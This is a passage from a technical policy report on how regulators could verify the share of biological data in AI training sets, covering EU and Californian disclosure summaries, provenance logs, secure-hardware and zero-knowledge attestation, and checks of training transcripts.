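A developer that trained only on genomes would probably reveal this by naming its sources. For a model trained on mixed data, the number of data points is as misleading as any other count of records. Developers can also publish much vaguer information. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's Californian disclosure as listing public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. These categories mostly describe where the data came from, so a regulator could not use them to work out whether any of it was biological, let alone how much.

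### Compliance so far

In the first year, few developers filled in the European form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found five summaries published by January 12, 2026, none from a major developer. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only brief descriptions of their training data. The likely reason, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* in Tech Policy Press, was that the Commission could not yet enforce the requirement.

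Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many more summaries had been published, but that their content was poor. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form requires the largest ones. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without specifying which version. Google had published one summary for a family of models. If one model in such a family had extra training on proteins, a shared summary could easily hide it.

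By early December the Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries and counted another 46 models that needed one but apparently had none. The Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives each summary two grades, one for its information and one for its usefulness to people with rights to protect. Small developers of open models did best, and one summary from the French company Pleias got A+ on both. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+.

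These grades measure how well developers filled in the form. The graders work from published documents and have no corpus to compare them with, so a false summary could earn an A+ if it were clear and complete. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, has the same limitation. Orr reports that in December 2025 the index found that the composition of training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems.

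No authority is known to have checked a published summary against the data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published a summary. So the Office is checking whether summaries exist, and it may check whether developers filled them in correctly. But the European Commission's notice rules out checking "whether specific content has been used", and an auditor of biological data would have to do roughly that.

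In California, the dispute is still about whether the state may require summaries at all. xAI argued that the state's disclosure law, AB 2013, forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

### How a provenance log works

A provenance log is a record, kept during development, of which data entered training, where it came from and how the developer processed it. The idea comes partly from software companies, which list the components of a program in a "bill of materials" so that customers can find out whether it contains a faulty part. An AI bill of materials adds datasets and training settings to the list. A log that could support a claim about the biological share would be built up like this:

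1. The developer gives each dataset an identifier, with its name, version, source and category. An entry might be a particular release of UniProt in the category "protein sequences".
2. Software computes a hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's exact contents. With the common SHA-256 method, the code is 256 bits long however large the file is. Changing a single amino acid gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.
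3. For each processing step, such as removing duplicates or cutting the data into tokens, the software adds the version of the code, the token counts, and the hashes of the files before and after. The hashes that come out of one step should reappear at the start of the next, so a missing step leaves a visible gap.
4. The developer enters the sampling weights, which determine how many times the training program went through each dataset.
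5. When training ends, the software adds the hash of the finished weights, and the developer signs the whole log.

An auditor can calculate the biological share from such a log without opening the corpus. For the earlier corpus of 80 billion text tokens and 20 billion protein tokens, the fourth step would record one pass over the text and five over the proteins, so the biological share would be 56 percent.

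The hashes also allow spot checks. If an entry refers to a public database, the auditor can download the same release, run the logged processing code on it, and see whether the hashes match. A match shows that the file's label is accurate. This works only if the code produces exactly the same output every time, and a single shuffle with an unrecorded random seed would change the hash.

A large corpus may have millions of files, so checking every hash would be slow. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, avoid this with structures such as Merkle trees. In a Merkle tree, software hashes the file hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the entire corpus. To confirm that a file is in a corpus of a million, an auditor needs only about 20 hashes. The paper's design also links the same record to licences and to counters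 that track quotas in each pass over the data. A counter for biological tokens would give a regulator the numerator of the fraction directly.

### Two designs from 2026

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes the more complete list of log entries. The log would contain dataset identifiers, versions, hashes and sampling policies, the training code, the software environment, the start and end times, and the hash of the resulting model. It would store some other entries, including the random seeds and the type of chip, only as hashes. An auditor could not read those values, but if the developer later disclosed them, the auditor could use the hashes to confirm that they were the original ones.

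The developer would sign the log and bind it to the hash of the model file. A checkpoint at the entrance to a company's systems, which Tan and colleagues call a "promotion gate", would allow, quarantine or block each incoming model depending on the evidence supplied with it. In their example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and comes in a file format that can run hidden code. The gate quarantines the model until somebody supplies the missing evidence. A regulator could likewise treat a model as covered by a rule until its developer produces a log that shows otherwise.

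Tan and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they tested no models and measured no costs. Their main concern, unlike a regulator's, is protecting companies from outsiders who tamper with models. A signature protects well against that, but much less well against a developer that signs a false account of its own training.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that addresses this problem by having the training platform, rather than the developer, sign the bill of materials. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings to a platform run by someone else. The platform trains the model, records the training details, hashes every file and signs the bill of materials with its own key. Since the developer can't run its own code there, it can't easily train on one dataset and have the platform record another.

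Producing the signed record added little time to training. Training for five passes over the data took 13.1 seconds on average, and the record took another 0.39 seconds. With 100 passes, training took 231 seconds and the record 0.38, less than 0.2 percent of the total. But these were small jobs on a single consumer graphics card. The platform handles only classification and regression on tables and images, and nobody trained a language model or a protein model on it.

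Hashing a far larger corpus would still take little computing time. Ten trillion tokens of text come to about 40 terabytes. At half a gigabyte per second per processor core, hashing them would take 22 hours on one core or 13 minutes on a hundred. The main obstacle is that large developers write their own training code and change it constantly, which the platform forbids. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that secure hardware, which can sign a record of whatever code ran on it, might later allow more freedom.

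### What a signature proves

To sign a log, the developer's software hashes it and combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the developer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed this exact log, and it hasn't changed since. This helps auditors because the developer can't quietly edit the log after an investigation begins, or easily deny having made it.

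A valid signature is not evidence that a log is true or complete, because the software signs whatever list it receives. If a developer understates the amount of DNA data in its training set and signs the log, the signature will still pass every check.

Because the log contains the hash of the weights, an auditor can confirm that the model on sale is the one in the log, but this doesn't prove that the model was trained on the listed dataset. A developer can write the hash of any model next to the hash of any dataset, and both hashes will be correct even if the model was never trained on that dataset. AIBoMGen makes the link between dataset and model stronger because the platform's operator carries out the training, so the auditor has to trust the operator instead of the developer. The auditor also has to trust that nobody stole the platform's key or broke out of the container, the sealed-off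 environment in which each job runs. Vandendriessche and colleagues list both as remaining risks.

Even an honest operator would not notice a misleading label, because the AIBoMGen platform checks whether a dataset has a valid structure but not whether its contents match what the developer intended or described. If a developer uploaded a file of genomes under the name "web text", the platform would hash the file, train on it and sign the name. Someone would have to inspect the file's contents to detect the mislabeling.

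### Labels that are wrong without deceit

Developers often don't know exactly what is in their datasets, because they got the data from others. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that audits widely used AI datasets, documented problems with the datasets' licences and attribution. Akgül and colleagues cite these audits as evidence that ambiguous or missing metadata undermines legal compliance and reproducibility. A developer that copies such metadata into its log will copy the errors too, and signing the log will not correct them.

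The audits are only indirect evidence about biological data. Seeing that a file contains proteins is much easier than finding out who owns a collection of web pages, so data-type labels are probably more accurate than licence labels. But missing documentation is a problem for both. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, which found that only 44.2 percent of models had a model card, the standard description of a model.

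A dataset can also be correctly named and still contain material its users don't know about. Vandendriessche and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images in which a Stanford investigation found child sexual abuse material. A log entry of "LAION-5B" with the right hash would have been accurate, but an auditor could not have learned about this material from it. Similarly, an entry for a web scrape can be accurate even if the scrape includes a few large genome archives.

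### How a log goes wrong

Leaving out a dataset is the simplest way to falsify a log, and also an easy mistake, especially when a different team did the fine-tuning. An auditor can sometimes detect a large omission from the compute used. Suppose the log lists one trillion tokens of text and omits 1.2 trillion nucleotides, at one token each. The run then took 2.2 times as much compute as the listed data would require, and an auditor should be able to see the excess in records of chip use. The auditor would probably miss an omission of 5 percent, because outsiders rarely know a run's chip efficiency that precisely.

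Putting a dataset in the wrong category leaves no such trace, because the token counts and compute are still correct. TheBioCollection, the corpus described earlier that mixes tagged sequences with prose about biology, could honestly be logged as "scientific text". A regulator can prevent some of this by defining the categories itself, but the auditor still has to open a sample of files from every category. Files in the category with the most tokens deserve particular attention, because a small error rate there can hide a lot of biological data.

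Source information can also be lost when datasets are merged. Developers usually combine their sources, remove duplicates, shuffle the records and split them into files of equal size. If the log begins after this point, it may contain a single entry such as "training mix, version 7", with a valid hash but no sources. Counts from before the merge can be misleading because removing duplicates changes the proportions. Suppose a developer starts with one trillion tokens each of text and protein, and removing duplicates eliminates 10 percent of the text but 60 percent of the protein, since protein databases hold many near-identical sequences. The raw counts give a biological share of 50 percent, while the true figure is 0.4 ÷ 1.3, or 31 percent. Developers can avoid this problem by attaching a source label to every record before the merge and keeping it through every later step.

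Many logs will also be written after the work they describe. Orr argues that dataset documentation typically reconstructs a messy, improvised process as a clean sequence of steps. Some tools automate this reconstruction. ALOHA, described by Vandendriessche and colleagues, generates bills of materials for models already on Hugging Face from the information their developers uploaded. Such a tool doesn't monitor training, so it can't detect a swapped dataset or an unreported processing step. But it may be the only option for existing models, because most mainstream training platforms have no built-in way to track provenance. The EU's rules let developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 leave gaps in their training data summaries if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve.

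For new models, a regulator could require developers to deposit a hash of the log at regular intervals during training. The hash reveals nothing about the data, but it commits the developer to what the log contained on that date. If the developer later altered those entries, they would no longer match the hash. A developer could still falsify the log from the beginning, but it would have to do so before knowing what an auditor would ask.

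### Liability and cross-checks

A developer who signs a false log takes a real legal risk. In the EU, where developers must complete their summaries accurately and in good faith, fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties probably discourage lies more than vagueness, and the published summaries are full of vague statements. The AI Accountability Lab found phrases such as "may use" where the form required a description of what the company had done. Asking for one signed number, the biological share in a specified unit, would leave much less room for vagueness, because a developer would have to give the right figure, give a wrong one, or obviously refuse to answer.

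A false log also has to agree with records that other people hold. When a developer buys data, the seller has a contract and an invoice, and an auditor can ask the seller what it delivered. Inside the company, storage systems record file sizes and dates, and engineers discuss datasets in messages that a court can order the company to hand over, as happened in the New York copyright cases. Staff may also come forward, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. A company with hundreds of engineers would find it difficult to keep a false log consistent with all of these sources.

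These checks work less well for biological data than for most other kinds. Anyone can download the main sequence databases free of charge, so there may be no seller to ask. The files are also small enough that the 1.2 trillion nucleotides in the earlier example would fit on an ordinary external drive. Many developers of biological models are university groups, sometimes with only a handful of people, who could agree on a false account or may have kept few records. For such a small team, the records of chip use may be the best independent check on a log, but they can't show whether the model was trained on protein sequences or text.

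## Proofs from secure hardware and cryptography

A developer's signature on a log proves who signed it, but not that training happened as the log describes. Attestation is meant to prove the latter. An attestation is a signed statement that a given computation ran on given inputs, backed by secure hardware or a cryptographic proof. In principle, a developer could use one to convince an auditor that under half of its training tokens are biological without revealing any of the tokens.

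### Counting inside a protected processor

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. Software outside it, including the machine's operating system, can't read or change what is inside. The processor holds a secret key for signing evidence of what ran in the protected area. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the key, which anyone can use to check the signature.

A developer could attest a biological share like this:

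1. The developer and the auditor agree on a counting program, which labels each token as biological or not and adds up the totals. The auditor notes the program's hash.
2. The developer runs the program on the corpus inside the protected area. The software there computes a hash of the data as it reads them, which serves as the corpus's fingerprint.
3. The program returns a result, say 41 percent, and the processor signs a short statement containing the program's hash, the fingerprint and the result.
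4. The developer also trains the model inside a protected area. The processor signs another statement, with the fingerprint of the training data and the hash of the finished weights.

The auditor checks the signatures and the program's hash, then compares the two fingerprints. If they match, these weights were trained on the same corpus that was 41 percent biological. An ordinary provenance log can't establish this link.

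### Early work on attesting proportions

Research on this problem began with data about people. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) sought ways for developers to prove facts such as the proportion of women in a dataset. They considered secure hardware too hard to deploy and cryptographic proofs too slow, so they tried two other methods.

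One approach was to split the data into two random-looking parts and send them to separate servers, which count and train together. Neither server can read the data unless the two collude. Counting took few resources, but training took between 18 and 35 minutes and required up to 1,438 gigabytes of communication, even though the models were tiny. The network for census data had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units.

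The other method inferred the proportion from the model's weights, using a classifier trained on 1,000 models with known training data. It worked perfectly on census models trained on only women or only men. But when the true proportion was about half and the classifier was set to wrongly accept 5 percent of models, it accepted only 13 percent of those it should have. A rule about "primarily" biological data would need the most accuracy in this range.

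Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) turned to secure hardware in *Laminator*. Their system runs ordinary Python code in a protected area of an Intel processor, so it can attest any property that a program can compute. Attesting the distribution of race and sex in two datasets added between 0.36 and 2.05 percent to the running time, and attesting a training run added at most 0.32 percent. The system can also link statements through shared hashes, as in the steps above.

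Laminator's largest model had only 14.7 million weights, and all the training ran on a general-purpose processor. Training one small text model on 37,500 film reviews took two and a half days. Larger models need graphics chips, and their datasets often don't fit in protected memory.

### PAL\*M

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It combines Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), with an Nvidia H100 graphics chip that can sign evidence about its own configuration. The final attestation covers both chips.

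A dataset too large for protected memory stays on an ordinary disk, where whoever controls the machine could swap the files after the software has hashed them. PAL\*M therefore fingerprints each record at the moment the program reads it. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary hash changes with the order. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash instead:

fingerprint = h(r₁) × h(r₂) × … × h(rₙ) mod q,

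where h turns a record into a large number and "mod q" means taking the remainder after division by a prime number q. Multiplication gives the same result in any order. As a toy example, suppose three records have the values 3, 5 and 7, and q is 11. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 in whatever order the program reads them. If someone replaces the record worth 5 with one worth 4, the remainder becomes 7. The real q has more than 600 digits, which makes it impractical to find another dataset with the same fingerprint. The system also attaches each record's position in the dataset before hashing it, so that the machine's owner can't supply record 900 when the program asks for record 12.

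A record that the program reads five times enters the product five times, which could solve the problem of uneven passes. Suppose the text files have the fingerprint T and the protein files P. A run with one pass over the text and five over the proteins should then produce T × P⁵ mod q, provided the records keep the same numbering. An auditor could check a declared number of passes with this calculation. Chantasantitam and colleagues didn't test this use, but it follows from their formula.

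They tested the system on a single server with one H100. The table gives average running times with the datasets on disk.

| Operation | Model and data | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset statistics | BookCorpus, about 74 million text records | 332 min | 577 min |
| Training from scratch | GPT-2 (124 million weights), BookCorpus | 401 min | 425 min |
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B, 52,000 instructions with answers | 258 min | 262 min |
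| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 min | 8.8 min |
| Chat sessions, 50 prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 min | 4.3 min |

They also fine-tuned and tested two models with about four billion weights each, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini. None of the datasets was biological.

The paper's headline figure is an overhead of under 11 percent for common operations, but its results for the exam and the chat sessions are slightly higher, at 11.2 and 11.4 percent. These percentages divide the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M. Compared with the running time without PAL\*M, both operations took about 13 percent longer.

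Dataset statistics, the operation closest to measuring a biological share, took 74 percent longer. Fingerprinting takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record whatever the operation, which is small compared with the 311 milliseconds needed to fine-tune Llama on one record but large compared with the 4 milliseconds needed to compute a simple statistic. When the dataset fitted in protected memory, one ordinary hash was enough and the overhead fell to 0.02 percent.

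Even the slower method is practical for a large corpus. Ten trillion tokens, in records of 1,024 tokens each, make about ten billion records. Fingerprinting them would take about 6,800 hours on one processor core, or about seven hours on a thousand cores. A developer would need to do this only once for each version of the corpus.

Attesting the training of a large model is much further off. The GPT-2 run took less than seven hours on one chip. At the chip's peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, that would be at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/4,000 of the old American threshold for biological models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B was trained on 768 chips, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work. The fingerprint is well suited to such training, since each machine could fingerprint its own part of the data and the auditor could multiply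 the results. But the auditor would also need evidence about every machine and a way to deal with any machine that misbehaved.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a computation was correct while keeping its inputs secret. It needs no trusted hardware. The software rewrites the computation as equations between polynomials and checks them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The points come from a set of about 2^254 numbers, so a false equation has almost no chance of passing.

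Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed a procedure called ZKAudit that could cover both the count and the training:

1. The developer publishes commitments to the training data. Like a hash, a commitment fixes the data without revealing them.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which the training program reads the data.
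3. For each batch, the developer proves that the program computed the model's predictions, the errors and the new weights correctly.
4. The developer publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
5. The auditor sends a question in the form of a program. The developer runs it on the committed data and returns the answer with a proof.

The question could be what fraction of the training tokens is biological. In the closest experiment, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues priced an audit that assigns each item in a dataset to a group and computes summary statistics. The audit cost $108 for 1,020 pictures of flowers, or about ten cents each. At that price, auditing ten billion records would cost about a billion dollars. Recognising long runs of A, C, G and T takes far less computation than analysing a photograph, so a biological count should cost much less per record, but nobody is known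 to have measured that cost.

Proving the training is the harder part. The table shows the longest proving times for four systems, including the earlier system Kaizen. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compiled the Kaizen figures in *zkLLMPoT*, where they call a proof of full training "prohibitively expensive" for the type of model behind chatbots.

| System | Model size | What one proof covers | Proving time |
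|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10 million weights | One training step | 882 s |
| ZKAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | 3.5 million weights | One training step on one image | 328 s |
| zkLoRA (Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025)) | 13 billion weights, nearly all frozen | One fine-tuning step on one example | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion weights | One evaluation on 512 tokens, with no training | 131 s, plus about half an hour per model for commitments |

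Checking a ZKAudit proof takes about 10 milliseconds and checking a zkLoRA proof takes less than four seconds, so the developer does nearly all the computation.

The last two systems handle much larger models because they prove less. zkLoRA covers LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. A zkLoRA proof therefore does not cover the data used to train the original weights. zkLLMPoT does not cover training at all, despite its name ("PoT" stands for "proof of training"). It proves how well a secret model predicts text that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. The times are sums of separate measurements of the model's components, rather than measurements of one complete proof. An auditor could use zkLLMPoT to measure how well a secret model predicts protein sequences, but the result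 would be only indirect evidence of what the model was trained on.

Fine-tuning takes far longer with cryptographic proofs than with secure hardware. In the PAL\*M experiments, fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights on 52,000 examples took under four and a half hours, including the attestation. For a model with three billion weights, Liao and colleagues needed 278 seconds per example, including the proof and the commitments. At that rate, 52,000 examples would take one chip more than five months.

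Akgül and colleagues report a faster method for LoRA that takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove each step, which would cut the same job to between 10 and 19 days. They also combine the proofs for all steps into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which an auditor can check in under 0.2 seconds. The proof also covers their data quotas, so it could include a limit on biological tokens.

Proving a full training run is not yet feasible. If each proof for a model with 13 billion weights covered 2,000 tokens and took the 803 seconds in the table, proofs for a trillion tokens would occupy 768 chips for about 17 years. xTrimoPGLM-100B took less than six months to train on that many chips. Proofs for that model would take even longer than this estimate, because it has almost eight times as many weights and its training changed all of them.

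*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties trust only cryptography, and secure hardware where they trust the hardware. For verifying the share of biological data, a zero-knowledge proof of the count may become practical well before a proof of the training. Until proofs of training are practical, secure hardware is the only affordable way to link the counted data to a large model.

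### Who checks the counting program

Either kind of attestation proves that a certain program returned a certain number. Whether that number is the biological share depends on how the program labels the data, and any classifier error affects the attested result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which trusted computing can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is correct.

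The auditor should therefore write the counting program, or at least read all of it. Laminator's design helps because the auditor's software keeps a list of approved programs and the claims each may support. The program must also account for repeated passes and count in the unit the rule specifies.

A deceptive developer could still disguise biological sequences by writing them in other letters. Keeping the data secret makes this easier, because the auditor can't read a sample of the tokens labelled "not biological".

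Two precautions would help against disguised data. The developer could commit to the corpus before seeing the counting program, so it would have to disguise the data without knowing what the program looks for. The program could also release a small random sample to the auditor, chosen using a seed that the auditor picks after the commitment. About 400 short passages would be enough to detect a large disguised dataset, and the developer would still keep almost all of its corpus secret.

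No program can reliably apply a definition of "biological" that depends on where a sequence came from. Laminator relies on certificates from trusted outside organisations for such facts, so the auditor would again have to trust somebody's records.

### Training outside the attested run

An attested run links one dataset to one set of weights, but the model may have had other training before or after it. The auditor can rule out earlier training if the attested program generates random starting weights itself. If the run started from an existing model, the auditor needs an attestation for that model too, and so on back to random weights. PAL\*M supports such chains because its fine-tuning attestations include the hash of the starting model. But the auditor can't follow the chain past a model trained without attestation. Any model built on Meta's ESM-2 would have this problem unless Meta repeated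 the training under attestation.

Later training is easier to detect, because it changes the weights and therefore their hash. An auditor with a copy of the released model can compare its hash with the attested one. Harmless changes also alter the hash, such as storing the weights less precisely to save memory, which developers often do and would have to attest too. PAL\*M can attest this step, which added 39 seconds to a 13-minute job for Llama-3.1-8B.

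If the public can only send queries to a model, the developer could show the auditor one model and serve another to customers. To rule this out, the developer would have to attest the answers as well. With PAL\*M, attesting a single prompt tripled the running time for Llama-3.1-8B, from 14.5 to 43 seconds, mainly because the system had to hash the whole model. Over 50 prompts, the overhead was modest, as the table above shows.

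The auditor must also approve the training code, because a program could load extra data without fingerprinting them. PAL\*M's attestation includes a hash of the virtual machine's software, so the auditor would notice an unapproved version, but somebody would have to review every change to the code. Attestation also can't reveal a second model that a developer trains on ordinary machines and never mentions, so a rule would have to make attestation a condition of release, or treat every model without an attestation as biological.

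### When the developer owns the machines

An attestation from secure hardware can be trusted only if the processor's signing key stays secret. Anyone who obtains the key can sign a false figure for the share of biological data in a corpus that never existed, and the signature will still pass verification. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that leaked keys would undermine Laminator and leave it to manufacturers to prevent leaks.

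Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all the ordinary software on the machine. They use Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that such an attacker can't forge an attestation or reuse an old one. But they exclude physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing.

These exclusions are reasonable for a company that rents machines from a cloud provider and wants to keep its data private. They are much harder to accept in regulation, where the developer is the party under suspicion and may own the machines. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from current processors. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to protect against physical attacks.

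A regulator could require attested runs to take place in a data centre that the developer doesn't control. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure already rent out protected graphics chips. A university group using them would need help from the cloud company's staff to get physical access to the hardware, which makes forgery much less likely. If a company trains models in its own data centre, the regulator would need inspectors or tamper-evident seals on the machines instead.

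## Checking a training run against its saved transcript

An auditor who can't rely on secure hardware can ask the developer for a training transcript, which contains the settings, the checkpoints saved during training, and the training data in the order the program used them. Training from one checkpoint on the next stretch of data should produce the next checkpoint, and the auditor can check this by redoing a few stretches. Since the transcript lists the data as the program read them, including repeated passes, the auditor can also calculate the share of biological data directly.

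### From proof of learning to proof of training data

The method began as a way to settle who owns a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that developers keep checkpoints and a list of the examples in each batch. Someone who stole the finished model would have its weights but not this history, which the owner could prove by letting a third party recompute some of the steps. A company could use the same records to check training it had outsourced. Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a history backwards from the finished weights takes at least as much work as training.

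That is a good defence against a thief who wants to save money. A regulator has a harder problem, because the developer really did train the model but may want to present a false history of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this problem "proof of training data". A developer trains the weights W\* on the data D\* and declares the data D. A valid procedure would almost always accept the declaration if D is the same as D\*, and almost always reject it if not, even if the developer spent more compute on the forgery than on the training.

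Choi and colleagues don't claim to have such a procedure, but they offer a set of tests that each catch some kinds of false transcript. The auditor could in principle retrain the whole model, though a government that did this routinely would need as much compute as all AI developers combined.

### A seed that depends on the data

Training usually starts from random weights and uses the data in random order. Software generates both from a seed, which is just a number. A developer that could choose the starting weights or the order freely might find a choice that makes a false dataset appear to lead to the real model. Choi and colleagues remove this freedom by computing the seed from the data:

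s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and ∘ means joining end to end. The developer picks the 32-bit number r, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public programs then turn s into the starting weights and the data order.

If a developer replaces one protein in its declaration with an English sentence, the seed changes, which changes the whole order. Its real checkpoints then no longer fit the declared order. The auditor can recompute the seed from the hashes of the items without reading the items.

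Developers have to adopt this method before training begins, so it can't help with existing models. The claim that nobody could find a random start leading to a chosen finished model rests on an informal argument, and Choi and colleagues note that the claim is false for single-layer models.

### The trace left by each segment

The auditor next has to find out whether the checkpoints fit the declared order, preferably without much retraining. Choi and colleagues found that a language model is briefly better at predicting the data it has just processed. They measure this with the loss, a number that is higher when the model's predictions are worse. The memorisation of an example d at a checkpoint W is

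M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d.

The held-out data come from the end of the random order, and the program never trains on them. A segment is the stretch of training between two checkpoints, and the jump in memorisation across segment i is

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

For example, suppose the average loss on held-out data falls from 3.25 to 3.20 during a segment, while the loss on one of the segment's own examples falls from 3.24 to 3.12. The memorisation of that example then rises from 0.01 to 0.08, a jump of 0.07.

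Most of the experiments used the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. Choi and colleagues trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They also examined three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights, because the research group EleutherAI had published the models' checkpoints and exact data order.

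On average, memorisation of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment, and then it faded. A sample of 1 percent of the data was often enough to see this, and 0.1 percent was sometimes enough. The effect was stronger in larger models. By the end of training, it was faint in the smallest Pythia model but still clear in the largest.

To test the order, the auditor finds the median jump for the whole corpus and counts how many of a segment's examples exceed it. If the declared order is false, each example has about an even chance of exceeding the median, and at least 65 out of 100 would do so only about 0.2 percent of the time. The same measurements expose transcripts that join two different runs, because the model's memory of earlier segments stops abruptly at the join. They also expose checkpoints that no training produced.

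Nobody is known to have tried these tests on a model trained on DNA or proteins. Protein databases hold many near-identical sequences, so a held-out protein may have a close relative in the segment, and the model would then improve on both. Losses also differ between types of data, because picking the next nucleotide from four options is much easier than picking the next word piece from tens of thousands. The jump cancels any constant difference, but in a mixed corpus an auditor should still compare each type of data with held-out data of the same type.

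### Data claimed but never used

A developer could lower its declared biological share by listing text that it never trained on. To the model, this phantom data would be no different from held-out data, and Choi and colleagues use that to estimate how much of it a segment could contain. The auditor calculates the jump for a sample of held-out examples and notes the value below which the lowest 10 percent fall. The upper bound on the phantom share of the segment is then

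λ = (fraction of the segment's examples below that value) ÷ (fraction of held-out examples below it).

If 1 percent of the segment's examples are below the value, λ is 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.1, so at most about 10 percent of the segment is phantom data. If half the segment were phantom data, that half alone would put 5 percent of the examples below the value, so λ would be at least 0.5.

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by secretly leaving out 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's data. Using a 1 percent sample of the data, the test consistently distinguished complete segments from those with omissions, even small ones. The bound was too loose to be useful for the smallest Pythia model but tight for the two larger ones. Because λ is only an upper bound, a high value doesn't prove that data are missing, but the auditor can use it to choose which segments to retrain.

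Excluding retraining, the tests of data order and phantom data together use about 1.3 percent as much compute as training. For each segment, the auditor needs four sets of losses, each on 1 percent as many examples as the segment holds. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same example, so the total is 4 × 1 percent ÷ 3, or about 1.3 percent.

### Undeclared data and retraining

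Data that a developer used but did not declare are harder to detect, because an auditor can't test the model's memory of examples the auditor doesn't have. Choi and colleagues simulated this by adding either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent more data in the form of computer code to one segment of the GPT-2 run. The memorisation test showed no difference in either case. But the weights had moved unusually far between the two checkpoints, which would lead an auditor to retrain that segment.

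To do so, the auditor starts from the earlier checkpoint, Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the declared data, and obtains new weights, Ŵᵢ. The test compares these with the developer's checkpoint, Wᵢ:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖),

where the double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. If the weights move 10 units during the segment and the rerun ends 0.2 units from the developer's checkpoint, the error is about 2 percent. The auditor sets the acceptable error by repeating honest runs and seeing how much they differ.

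Retraining exposed both kinds of addition. In a similar experiment with the smallest Pythia model, it exposed an addition of only about 3 percent (1/32) of the same type of text. Retraining can therefore detect small additions, since 5 percent of a GPT-2 segment is about 25 million tokens, or less than 0.3 percent of the whole run. But the auditor has to retrain the right segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

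The type of data probably matters too. Computer code is very different from web text, which may be why 5 percent was enough to notice. Undeclared protein data should stand out at least as much in a supposedly text-only run, but it may be harder to notice in a run that openly includes a lot of other protein data.

The tests have other gaps. A developer that both adds and omits data can keep the distance between checkpoints normal, although the test for phantom data may then reveal the omission. Misreporting a setting, such as the learning rate (which controls how much each step changes the weights), might mask other discrepancies. The tests also can't detect very small edits to the weights.

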